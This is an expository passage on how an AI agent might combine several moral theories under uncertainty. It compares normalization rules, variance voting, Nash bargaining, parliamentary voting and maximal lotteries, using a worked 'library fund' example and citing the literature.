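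Adding more models can only reduce the number of verdicts, and an extreme model can remove nearly all of them. MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent with 99.99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 0.01 per cent in a theory on which nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. The agent can either save a hundred lives or cure a different person's headache. Utilitarianism scores these options at 1,000,000 and 1. The other theory does not rank them, so one way of filling in its scores gives the headache a trillion and the lives 1, enough to reverse the result. If the agent requires agreement across every way of filling in the scores, it has no reason to save the hundred lives. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we need not treat those invented scores as comparable with utilitarianism's. They rescale each set by a fixed rule, which leaves the other theory with too little influence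 to block saving the lives.

Wang considers three things an agent could do after recognising a hard choice: ask a person, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference, as people sometimes do when they deliberate. Wang is wary of the last, because the new objectives might conflict with ours and would be harder to inspect. Picking at random is fine for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but seems wrong when one of the options is taking a stranger's money. Asking a person is too slow for a car in traffic, but an agent that has not yet taken money from the stranger's account can usually wait for an answer.

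## Putting components on one scale by a fixed rule

A designer who has no defensible exchange rate between welfare, rights and promises can still rescale each component's scores by a fixed rule, which is called normalization, and add up the results. The aim is for a component's influence to depend only on the agent's credence in it, so that rewriting the promises scores on a scale from 0 to 20 would not change the outcome. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call this the principle of equal say in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020).

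In their example, an agent puts total and average utilitarianism on one scale by picking a case where it treats the stakes as equal under both views, and the choice of case determines which view prevails. If the agent equates the stakes in a world with one inhabitant, the total view determines the answer to almost every real question about population, even if the agent finds the average view much more credible. If it equates them in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost every answer.

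MacAskill and colleagues recommend normalization only when there is no fact about how two theories compare, because then nobody can object that more is really at stake under one of them.

### Equal ranges

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the best-known rule in 2000 and called it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In each decision, every theory's best option counts as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. To apply the rule, the agent subtracts a component's lowest score from each of its scores and divides by the difference between its highest and lowest. In the library fund case, every component's scores run from 0 to 10, so the agent divides them all by 10 and builds the library, as it did when it used the original scores.

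Lockhart compared the rule to an election, which counts all ballots equally however strongly the voters feel. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objected that the rule treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, added that the rule is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalize the distance between each theory's average score and its highest score. Amartya Sen made a similar complaint in 1970 about using the same rule to combine people's utilities. He pointed out that it would be equally symmetrical to give each person's worst option 0 and make that person's scores for all the options add up to 1.

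The choice between these rules can change what the agent does. Under Sen's alternative, the totals in the library fund case are 0.39 for A, 0.36 for C and 0.25 for B, so the agent takes the stranger's money, whereas under Sepielli's rule it builds the library.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some rules are clearly worse than others at giving theories equal say. On one theory, most options might be nearly as good as possible and a few disastrous. A second theory might be its exact mirror image, with most options near the bottom and a few triumphs. A rule that gives equal say should give both theories the same influence. Sepielli's alternative gives more to the first, because that theory's average is close to its maximum, and Sen's gives more to the second. Sen's rule favours welfare in the library fund case because welfare, with scores of 10, 2 and 0, is a theory of the second sort.

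Lockhart's rule treats the mirror images alike but fails another test. Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory that divides all acts into permissible and forbidden. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. If the two theories have equal ranges over everything she might ever do, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as a drop from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. Even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001 per cent, its objection to lying would outweigh saving about 200 lives, so under the rule Sophie should not lie.

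This case counts against equalizing ranges over all possible options, which is not quite what Lockhart proposed. If Sophie equalizes them over the two options available to her, she follows the theory in which she has 99 per cent credence, so she lies.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. The standard deviation is its square root. Let mᵢ be the mean of component i's scores, sᵢ their standard deviation and pᵢ the agent's credence in the component. The agent chooses the option x with the highest total of

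pᵢ × (CWᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / sᵢ

over all the components. MacAskill and colleagues call this variance voting. A component that scores every option the same has a standard deviation of zero, but it has no effect on the choice, so the agent can leave it out.

The library fund case works out as follows.

| Component | Mean | Standard deviation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare (0.40) | 4.00 | 4.32 | 1.39 | −0.46 | −0.93 |
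| Rights (0.35) | 6.33 | 4.50 | −1.41 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Promises (0.25) | 4.33 | 4.19 | −0.32 | −1.03 | 1.35 |
| Weighted total | | | −0.02 | −0.16 | 0.18 |

The agent builds the library, and multiplying any component's scores by a positive number would not change that. Variance voting also limits the influence of the fanatical theory, which determined the result of the plain weighted sum with 0.1 per cent of the credence. Under variance voting, that theory lowers C's total by less than 0.002.

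### Two arguments for variance

The appeal to examples leaves several rules standing, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two ways of making "equal say" exact.

The first starts from a theory that scores all options the same and so has no influence on the choice. A theory's influence is then its distance from the nearest uniform theory. With three options, each set of scores is a point in three-dimensional space. Welfare is at (10, 2, 0), the nearest uniform point is (4, 4, 4), and the distance between them is √(6² + 2² + 4²), or about 7.5. In general, the nearest uniform point is the mean repeated, and the distance is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options. The number of options is the same for every component, so giving all components the same distance means giving them the same standard deviation.

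The argument assumes finitely many options that all count equally, and straight-line distance. If we instead measure distance by adding up the differences on each option, the rule equalizes the average distance from the median score. If we measure it by the largest single difference, we get Lockhart's equal ranges, so his rule is less arbitrary than Sepielli suggested. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they admit that it is not obviously the correct choice. In the library fund case, C wins under all three measures. With three options, the average distance from the median is always a third of the range, so the two alternatives give the same result.

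The second argument uses voting power, a voter's chance of deciding an election when nothing is known about the other votes. Suppose an agent does not yet know how it will divide its credence, and we raise its credence in one theory by a tiny amount p.

1. Take two options that the theory scores d points apart. The extra credence reverses the agent's ranking of them only if the theory's less preferred option was ahead by less than about p × d.
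2. When p is tiny, the chance of such a narrow lead is proportional to p × d.
3. On the theory's own scale, a reversal is worth d points. The expected gain is therefore proportional to p × d².
4. Adding up d² over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. Theories gain equally from extra credence only if their variances are equal.

Stopping at the second step would equalize the average difference between pairs of options instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the size of the gain should count, because by utilitarian standards much less is gained by winning a decision about a pinprick than one about a million deaths. The proof also requires that the agent start out equally ignorant about every option, and that the availability of one option not make another more likely to be available. The last condition is unrealistic, since an agent that could raid an account can nearly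 always leave it alone.

So variance is the only fair measure if one accepts either straight-line distance or this account of voting power, including its assumptions about ignorance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor variance because it is the only rule that both arguments can support. That gives reasonable grounds to prefer it to its rivals, but it does not show that equalizing any such statistic leads to good decisions.

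### Components that only rank

MacAskill and colleagues extend normalization to components that supply only a ranking, without scores. They calculate the component's Borda scores and give them the same variance as the other components' scores. Components that are already comparable with one another stay on their shared scale, and the agent normalizes that scale as a whole.

If the rights component supplied only its ranking (B, then C, then A), its Borda scores would be 2, 0 and −2. The totals would be 0.05 for A, −0.02 for B and −0.03 for C, so the agent would steal. The original rights scores put C almost level with B, and evenly spaced ranks lose that information.

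*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* objects to such numbers for much the same reason that Tarsney objected to the Borda count. MacAskill and colleagues say the numbers are only a way to reach a decision and don't represent choiceworthiness. The paper also doubts that purely ordinal theories deserve any credence. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and giving $4,999 above bombing a school, but it could not represent the second gap as much larger than the first. The paper finds imprecise scores, represented by a range of numbers, more plausible. This gives designers a reason to ask for rough strengths of preference before settling for ranks.

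### An option that every component ranks last

Suppose the agent could also hand the library fund to a fraudster (D). D scores −1 on welfare and −100 on both rights and promises. It is the worst option on every component, so one would expect adding it to make no difference.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 10 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Rights | 0 | 10 | 9 | −100 |
| Promises | 3 | 0 | 10 | −100 |
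| Total without D | −0.02 | −0.16 | 0.18 | – |
| Total with D | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.14 | −1.38 |

The agent now takes the stranger's money. The standard deviation of the rights scores has risen from 4.5 to 46.2 and that of the promises scores from 4.2 to 45.3, while that of the welfare scores has hardly changed. C's 9-point lead over A on rights was 2 standard deviations and is now about 0.2. Nearly all the influence of rights and promises now counts against an option that was never going to win.

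A less extreme D, with scores of −3 on rights and promises, would still put A slightly ahead. The agent also switches from C to A under other measures of spread. Lockhart's rule gives totals of 0.95 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.63 for C. Equalizing the average distance from the median, or the average difference between pairs, leads to the same switch.

This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the agent has reversed its ranking of A and C even though the components score them exactly as before. It also violates Contraction Consistency, since removing D changes the choice back to C. A person who wants the agent to raid the account can therefore make it do so just by adding a very bad option.

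### The doomsday trolley

Ecoffet and Lehman found the same failure in a trained agent. Their variance voting has to handle a series of moves, not a single choice, so for each theory i a network learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total choiceworthiness the theory can expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues with its usual policy. The agent takes the action for which the sum over theories of

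Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

is highest. Here Cᵢ is the agent's credence in the theory and μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ across the actions available in that state. To get σᵢ², the program takes the variance of Qᵢ across the actions in each state and averages it over the states the agent visits. The constant ε, one millionth in their experiments, prevents division by zero.

The training method is called Variance-SARSA, after an existing technique whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action. After each move, the program adjusts Qᵢ(s, a) towards

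Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢ × Qᵢ(s′, a′),

where Wᵢ is the choiceworthiness of the move itself, s′ is the new state and γᵢ is a discount on the future. The important part is a′, the action the agent actually takes next. The more common method, Q-learning, would use the action that theory i likes best, as though the theory were sure to get its way. In one test, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push a large man in front of the trolley. With Q-learning it often told the lie and then did not push. Utilitarianism had voted for the lie in the expectation of a push, then lost the next vote. Deontology objects to the lie, and without the push it saves nobody. Variance-SARSA avoided this apart from minor instabilities.

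Variance voting did well in other ways. Unlike the agents trained with Nash voting, those trained with variance voting responded to the number of people at risk even in a single trolley problem, and they chose the compromise of flipping the switch when the credences were close. Multiplying deontology's scores by ten changed the decisions of an agent that added up unnormalized scores, but not those of an agent that used variance voting.

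Ecoffet and Lehman then gave the agent an extra action that harms a very large number of people.

| Outcome | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the switch, harming one person | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing, harming X people | −X | 0 |
| Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |

The agent never triggered doomsday. But in many cases where it had flipped the switch before, it now did nothing, because the new action increased the variance of utilitarianism much more than that of deontology. In a single vote with X at 10, the agent needs a credence in utilitarianism above 0.50 to flip the switch when it has only the first two options, and above 0.77 when doomsday is added. The trained agent averaged its variances over many states, so its exact thresholds were different. The extra action did not affect Nash voting.

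### Deleting options that nobody wants

An obvious repair is to delete every option that all the components rank below the same alternative before calculating any variances. This removes D and doomsday, and the agent goes back to building the library and flipping the switch. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this repair fails if the agent has even a little credence in a theory that favours the bad option. Suppose the agent gives 0.1 per cent credence to a theory on which all that matters is that the fraudster gets the money. The components no longer all rank D below the same alternative, so D stays on the list and A wins again. Adding the new theory
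changes the choice among A, B and C, even though the theory is indifferent between them and has almost no votes.

Deletion also makes the choice depend on tiny differences in the scores of options that will not win. If D scored 9.9 on welfare, it would be worse than A on every component, so the agent would delete it and build the library. If D scored 10.1, the agent would keep it and steal.

Deletion doesn't help with copies of an option either, because no copy is worse than another. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options in which two theories both have a variance of 54. When the agent learns that one option can be carried out in two equivalent ways and counts it twice, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses influence. To remedy this, they use the same measure of option sizes that they use for the Borda count.

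Ecoffet and Lehman suggest counting only the actions the agent's current policy takes, but they did not test this. They suspect Arrow's theorem may rule out any complete fix.

### Which options to count

All of these failures come from narrow normalization, which calculates the spread over only the available options. Broad normalization calculates the spread once, over every option the agent might ever face, and keeps the result.

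Narrow normalization is worse than the example of D suggests, because it can bring back the original cycle. When there are only two options, any narrow method gives each component's preferred option the same advantage over the other, however far apart the component scores them, so adding up the results is the same as a weighted majority vote. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this to prove that every narrow method leads some agent to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The library fund agent has such a cycle. It builds the library when it sees all three options, but it accepts every trade in the simple money pump when offered swaps one at a time.

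Making decisions separately can also hurt a narrow agent when no trader is involved. One of Sepielli's objections to Lockhart's rule is that it can lead to courses of action that are worse than others available. The three motions that together left every component worse off are an example, because each is a choice between two options and a narrow agent passes all three.

Gustafsson extended his 2022 argument against My Favourite Theory to variance normalization. In his main case, an agent has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new argument will soon favour one of them, raising its credence in that theory to, say, 0.6. The agent will then choose between a safe option that scores 4 on both theories and a partisan option that scores 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other. With only two options, a narrow agent ignores the sizes of the gaps and chooses the partisan one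 whichever theory the argument favours. But whichever theory is true, the argument has only a 0.6 chance of favouring it. This policy therefore has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4, on each theory, whereas always choosing the safe option guarantees 4.

An agent whose units stay fixed cannot make this mistake, because it will choose the safe option in at least one of the two situations whatever exchange rate it uses. Gustafsson's case is therefore strong evidence against narrow normalization, but not against keeping the units fixed.

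With fixed units, the agent can again use a weighted sum of scores, which escapes Arrow's result. Broad normalization also allows a decision to matter more to one theory than to another. Whether to tell a lie may be a minor question for utilitarianism and a serious one for Kant's ethics, and narrow normalization has to ignore this difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad version for these reasons. MacAskill and colleagues, in a book published the same year with two of the same authors, tentatively prefer the narrow one, partly for the practical reason they gave against calculating Borda scores over all conceivable options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that the broad version is much harder to apply, but say that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not how to find it.

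Calculating a variance over all possible options requires a measure of how much each option counts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would give to facing various sets of options before it had any evidence. They reject using its current probabilities because the exchange rates would then drift as it learned, and it might choose an option knowing that it would later regret the choice. With such a measure, even some theories with no best or worst option have a finite variance, if extreme options are rare enough. But nobody has supplied this measure, and the result can depend on very small parts of it.

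Suppose D has 0.1 per cent of the measure in the library fund case and A, B and C share the rest equally. The agent still steals, because squaring the scores' distances from the mean gives a rare disaster great weight. It builds the library only if D's share is below about 0.08 per cent. If the agent equalized the average distance from the median instead, D would need a share of about 0.7 per cent to make it steal. If it equalized ranges, any share would be enough. The rule with the best mathematical support is therefore not the most robust one when the list contains rare extremes.

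Ecoffet and Lehman's formula averages over the states their agent visits, so the measure it uses depends on the agent's own behaviour. They construct a case in which training can never settle. The agent has equal credence in two theories that favour opposite first moves. When it makes the move that the second theory favours, the average variances are 1,252 for the first theory and 1,300 for the second. The first theory's lower variance gives its votes slightly more weight, so the agent switches moves. This reverses the variances, and the agent switches back. They think a training method that allows random choices would settle on making each move half the time, but they only outlined such a method. The problem did not arise in their experiments.

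A designer can avoid that loop by listing typical decisions, calculating each component's spread over the list and freezing the results before the agent starts. Adding a fraudster to one day's options then cannot change the exchange rates between components. But whoever writes the list is choosing those rates, and should check how the agent's decisions change when a few disasters are added to the list or removed from it.

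## Letting components bargain or draw lots

Normalization puts the components' scores on one scale so that the agent can add them up. A method from bargaining theory needs no common scale, because it multiplies the components' gains. Some writers would also make part of the decision at random.

### Multiplying gains

In 1950 John Nash considered people who can all gain by cooperating but disagree about how. Their disagreement point is what each gets if bargaining fails. Nash's solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains over that point. If one agreement gives two people gains of 4 each and another gives them 2 and 6, the rule selects the first, because its product is 16 and the other's is 12. The rule therefore tends to favour even gains.

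Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a weighted version to moral theories. Let uᵢ(x) be component i's score for x, dᵢ its score for the disagreement point and pᵢ the agent's credence in it. The agent chooses the x with the largest value of

(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ.

Here x can be any option, or lottery over options, that no component ranks below the disagreement point. A component's score for a lottery is the average of its scores for the possible results.

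This needs no common unit. Multiplying the rights scores by 5 multiplies every rights gain by 5, so the product is multiplied by 5^0.35 for every x and the winner stays the same. Adding a constant to all of a component's scores doesn't change its gains, because its score for the disagreement point shifts by the same amount. The way the agent counts theories doesn't affect the result either. If it divides its 0.40 credence in welfare evenly between two identical versions, each welfare gain appears twice in the product with an exponent of 0.20, which is equivalent to appearing once with an exponent of 0.40.

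The condition it gives up is Arrow's IIA. Whether A beats C depends on how the components score a third thing, the disagreement point. Nash did assume a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but his is a form of Contraction Consistency, which the solution satisfies as long as the disagreement point does not move. (The "Nash voting" of Ecoffet and Lehman is a different method, in which separately trained voters spend budgets.)

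### The library fund case with a compromise

Suppose that if bargaining fails, the agent holds a lottery in which each component's favourite option has a probability equal to the agent's credence in that component. A then has a probability of 0.40, B 0.35 and C 0.25. The lottery's expected value is 4.7 for welfare, 5.75 for rights and 3.7 for promises.

No other lottery over A, B and C is better for all three components. Weighting the welfare scores by 97, the rights scores by 86 and the promises scores by 28 gives A, B and C the same total, 1,054, so every lottery over them has that expected total too. A lottery that helped one component without hurting any other would have a higher total, so none exists. Bargaining therefore leaves the lottery unchanged, and the agent steals with a probability of 0.40.

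The agent might also have a compromise option, E, in which it asks the people it made the promise to whether it may spend half the fund on medicine, and builds a smaller library with the rest. E scores 7 on each component, for gains of 2.3, 1.25 and 3.3. Its weighted product is 2.03, and mixing it with any other option lowers the product, so the agent chooses E with certainty.

When the compromise is less attractive, the best bargain can be a lottery. If each component scored E at 6, the best bargain would give E a 92 per cent chance and B an 8 per cent chance. The rights component's expected score is 5.75 if bargaining fails, so E alone would raise it by only 0.25.

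Maximising expected choiceworthiness also selects E if a point means the same on every scale. But tripling the welfare scores makes A win by 12.75 to 12.60, while the bargain is still E.

### What happens if bargaining fails

When people fail to agree, something actually happens next, such as a strike. Nothing comparable happens between moral theories, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point as something to choose for the results it gives. They consider these candidates:

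- the lottery over favourites used above, which they call the random dictator point;
- the "anti-utopia" point, which gives every component its lowest available score;
- a point fixed from outside, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

The choice changes the result. In the library fund case, the lowest available score is 0 for every component. Starting from there, the best bargain is a lottery with a 45 per cent chance of A and a 55 per cent chance of C. B, which had a 35 per cent chance before, now has none. Without lotteries, this starting point would give no answer, because A, B and C are each the worst option for some component and so all have a product of zero.

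With only two options, the size of the components' preferences usually has no effect. Suppose one theory, with credence p, prefers the first option, and another prefers the second. If bargaining starts from the lowest scores, the agent chooses the first option with the probability q that maximises q^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p). This gives q = p, whatever the gaps between the scores. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves applies this to someone who is 90 per cent confident that eating meat is permissible and marginally better than abstaining, and 10 per cent confident that it is seriously wrong. If bargaining starts from the lottery over favourites, this person should eat meat with a probability of 90 per cent. Most people who think that stakes matter would expect them to abstain.

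Adding a third option can make the stakes affect the result again. Suppose two theories score three options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). If bargaining starts from (0, 0), the middle option wins whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

Greaves also found that the method gives almost no guidance if the agent has any credence in a theory that scores every option the same. No option can produce a gain on that theory, so every product is zero. The agent can leave such a theory out, much as it can under variance voting, but someone has to write that exception into the rule.

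It is also unclear whether credences should count twice, once in the lottery and again in the exponents. One participant in the online discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* argued that if the disagreement point already reflects credences, the theories should have equal weight in the bargaining. In the library fund case, E wins whether credences count once or twice.

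### Comparison with expected choiceworthiness

Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising

p₁ log(u₁(x) − d₁) + … + pₙ log(uₙ(x) − dₙ).

This looks like expected choiceworthiness with a logarithm added. A logarithm rises ever more slowly, so an extra point counts for less when a component has already gained a lot. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and starts from zero. One option gives each theory 1.5, and another gives one theory 2 and the other 1. If the scores are comparable, both options have the same expected choiceworthiness, but the first has the larger credence-weighted product, 1.5 against 1.41.

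This preference for compromise is part of the appeal of bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine James, who is dividing a donation between a charity for the poor and a charity for animals and is very unsure how to compare the two causes. Many people would want to give something to both. If every pound does as much good as the last, James maximizes expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to one charity, unless the two are exactly equal. Bargaining from the lowest scores divides the money in proportion to his credences.

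But James could also draw lots, with each charity's chance of winning the whole donation equal to his credence in the theory that favours it. This lottery has the same expected score as the split under each theory, so the bargaining approach ranks the two options equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to let a coin toss decide where all the money goes. Greaves adds that people like to hedge when they are unsure about facts, and bargaining between theories does not explain that. It seems that bargaining supports the split James wanted, but for a reason he would not accept.

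The same feature violates Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory which implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is no better than either. A bargaining agent can strictly prefer the coin toss, so Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that the agent's own ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms, does not apply to it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count the violation as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to expected choiceworthiness has to violate one of the axioms. They also find bargaining somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, though not immune to it.

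### Trading votes across decisions

Their most serious objection concerns how the agent divides up its decisions. Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving $1 million to homeless people and giving it to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality, and the combinations score as follows under each theory.

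| Combination | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over the four combinations together, the second wins. If she takes the two decisions separately, each has only two options, so she tosses a coin for each. Every combination then has a one-in-four chance, including the third, which scores −9 under both theories. The expected score under each theory is 0, compared with 9 from bargaining over the combinations together.

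The winning combination is a vote trade. Utilitarianism gives way on killing, where it has 1 point at stake, and gets its way on the donation, where it has 19. Common-sense morality does the reverse. The trade can hold even when credences differ greatly. If each decision went utilitarianism's way with probability p, it would expect 20p − 10 points without a trade, so it gains from the trade as long as p is below 0.95. Under ordinary majority voting, it would stop trading once its credence passed 0.5, because it could win both votes.

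Expected choiceworthiness with fixed units avoids this problem if the theories treat the two issues as separate. Normalizing the scores again for each decision does not, as the earlier example of the three motions showed. The problem therefore counts against bargaining only in comparison with fixed units.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that decisions need not be divided arbitrarily. They suggest that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should bargain over them together. This rule is sensible for people, but for machines it has the odd result that two agents with the same components and credences could act differently just because one can plan further ahead.

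In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, in the version published in 2024 they found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. The later conclusion seems fairer if the agent has no defensible exchange rate, but if it has one, Jenny's case is a good reason to use it.

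### Bargaining before a lottery

Newberry and Ord prefer to keep voting in the moral parliament but change how votes decide the outcome. Under their proportional chances voting, every delegate has one vote on each motion, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes on different motions, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. Without this negotiation, the method would be the random ballot, which Gibbard proved no voter can manipulate.

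The lottery is meant to give minorities something to bargain with. Under majority rule, 51 delegates can ignore the other 49. In a lottery, those 49 votes carry a 49 per cent chance of winning, so the majority has a reason to offer concessions.

Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira's dinner. Kira divides her credence between four views.

| View | Credence | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
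| Only human welfare matters | 0.40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of humans and pigs matters, but not that of clams | 0.30 | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 0.10 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 0.20 | Linguine or curry |

Her favourite theory recommends the pork pie, and the linguine is the dinner most likely to be permissible, with a probability of 0.50. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry because no delegates strongly object to it, while most object to the pie and the all-animals delegates object to the clams.

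That prediction is doubtful if dinner is the only motion. Kira would enjoy the curry least, so the human-welfare delegates rank it last and have no reason to support it unless the others offer them something on another motion. The delegates who care about pigs but not clams also prefer the linguine. A deal for the linguine that leaves out the ten all-animals delegates seems at least as likely. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the example has too little detail for a formal verdict, and it is hard to build a parliament into a machine if we have to guess how its members would bargain.

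The delegates believe this lottery will decide the outcome, but the agent does whatever receives the most votes. In the original proposal, which the *Polymath* discussion reproduces, Bostrom explained that this pretence takes away a majority's absolute power without the drawbacks of deciding at random.

The pretend lottery protects a minority only when a compromise is available. In the library fund case, E is such a compromise. Every component prefers E to the lottery, so all the delegates vote for E and it wins. Without E, they have no deal to make, and A wins as before. The rights delegates then get 0, although they bargained as if they had a lottery worth 5.75. If the same choice came up a hundred times, a real lottery would go their way about 35 times, but the pretend lottery never would.

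### Dividing a budget

Bargaining is easier to interpret when the agent is dividing money. Kaczmarek and colleagues treat each theory as the owner of a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. Each owner can spend its share as it likes or make contracts with the others, and the disagreement point is what happens if they all spend separately.

In one of their examples, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people seriously harms them. If she spent half her money as each theory recommends, one half would go to fertility treatment and the other to contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Let f, c and m be the shares of her money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. The theories' scores are 10f − 10c + 3m and 10c − 10f + 3m respectively.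 Both are 0 under the half-and-half split, so the product of the gains over that split is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when all the money goes to nets.

When the agent has nothing it can divide among the theories, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket instead. Suppose 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. The agent has equal credence in two views. On the first, all these animals count equally, and on the second, a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. A coin toss between the two views' preferred options has an expected value of 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft has a value of 18 and 9 respectively (the paper gives 16 and 8, which doesn't match its numbers of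 animals), so both views rank it above the coin toss.

Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* describes the methods behind the organisation's Moral Parliament Tool, which recommends how to divide money between charitable projects. Users set their credences in various worldviews. The tool can then follow the worldview with the highest credence, maximise expected choiceworthiness or another combination of the worldviews' scores, hold a vote of delegates, or simulate bargaining in which each worldview controls a share of the budget. The delegates vote on whole allocations, such as 90 per cent to tuberculosis and 10 per cent to cash transfers. Even when the tool follows a single worldview, it usually divides the money among several projects, because each project has diminishing returns.

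Rethink Priorities thinks bargaining is a more literal model of a charity or a movement than of one person, because the members of a group control resources, while a person's less credible beliefs cannot act by themselves. The library fund agent is more like the person in this respect. It could divide the fund, as E does, but it cannot give the rights component 35 per cent of a decision about theft.

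### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

Lotteries also offer a way around Arrow's theorem. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) drop the requirement of a transitive ranking and let the agent choose any lottery over its options. They instead require preferences to be continuous and convex, meaning roughly that they do not jump when a lottery changes slightly and that they respect mixtures. These conditions guarantee a best lottery, even when preferences are cyclic.

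They prove that Pareto and IIA, restated for lotteries, are then compatible with treating all voters equally, and that exactly one rule satisfies all three conditions. This rule uses the margins in pairwise votes. One lottery beats another if the average margin favours the first when we draw an option from each. The best lotteries, known as maximal lotteries, are those that no other lottery beats.

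For weighted components, we can use credences as votes. In the library fund case, A beats B by 0.30, B beats C by 0.50 and C beats A by 0.20. When three options form a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the agent chooses A with probability 0.50, B with 0.20 and C with 0.30. This lottery's average margin against any single option is zero. Against B, for example, A's win adds 0.50 × 0.30 and C's loss subtracts 0.30 × 0.50.

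The result assumes that components may rank the options in any order, but that each prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better outcome. The welfare component does not meet this condition. Suppose it compares B for certain with a lottery that gives A with probability 0.40 and C with probability 0.60. B is the better outcome 60 per cent of the time, so the condition would require welfare to prefer B. But welfare scores B at 2 and the lottery at 4, so it prefers the lottery.

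If the components maximise expected scores, as the welfare component does, Brandl and Brandt show that equal treatment is possible only when each component sorts the options into two classes. The rule is then approval voting, in which the option acceptable to the most voters wins. So their result helps an agent whose components only rank options or only forbid them, but not the library fund agent, unless that agent discards its scores.

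Brandl and Brandt object that the money pump offers the agent two options at a time. An agent that could choose any lottery over all three would pick the best one and have no reason to exchange it. But if the draw then selects A, a majority of 0.60 would pay to swap it for C, so the designer still has to stop the agent from reopening the decision.

### How the list of options affects the result

The table below shows what each method chooses when the list of options changes. D is the earlier option of handing the fund to a fraudster, which every component ranks last. X is a new option, knocking down a neighbour's house to build a slightly larger library. It scores −20 on both welfare and rights but 11 on promises. A single letter means the agent is certain to choose that option.

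| Method | A, B and C | C removed | D added | X added | E added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargain from the lottery over favourites | A 0.40, B 0.35, C 0.25 | A 0.65, B 0.35 | No change | A 0.38, C 0.62 | E |
| Nash bargain from the lowest scores | A 0.45, C 0.55 | A 0.65, B 0.35 | A | C | E |
| First method, but taking the most probable option | A | A | A | C | E |
| Maximal lottery | A 0.50, B 0.20, C 0.30 | A | No change | No change | B 0.20, C 0.30, E 0.50 |

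If the agent bargains from the lowest scores, adding D makes it certain to steal. D lowers the starting point for rights and promises to −100, so every other option counts as a large gain for them, and the differences in how they score those options barely affect the result. Normalization failed in much the same way.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a similar case, in which a grant-maker receives a proposal to inject rats with random chemicals. They suggest finding the lowest scores among only the Pareto-optimal options. This removes D, but a theory with very little credence could put it back. Deleting bad options before normalizing has the same weakness.

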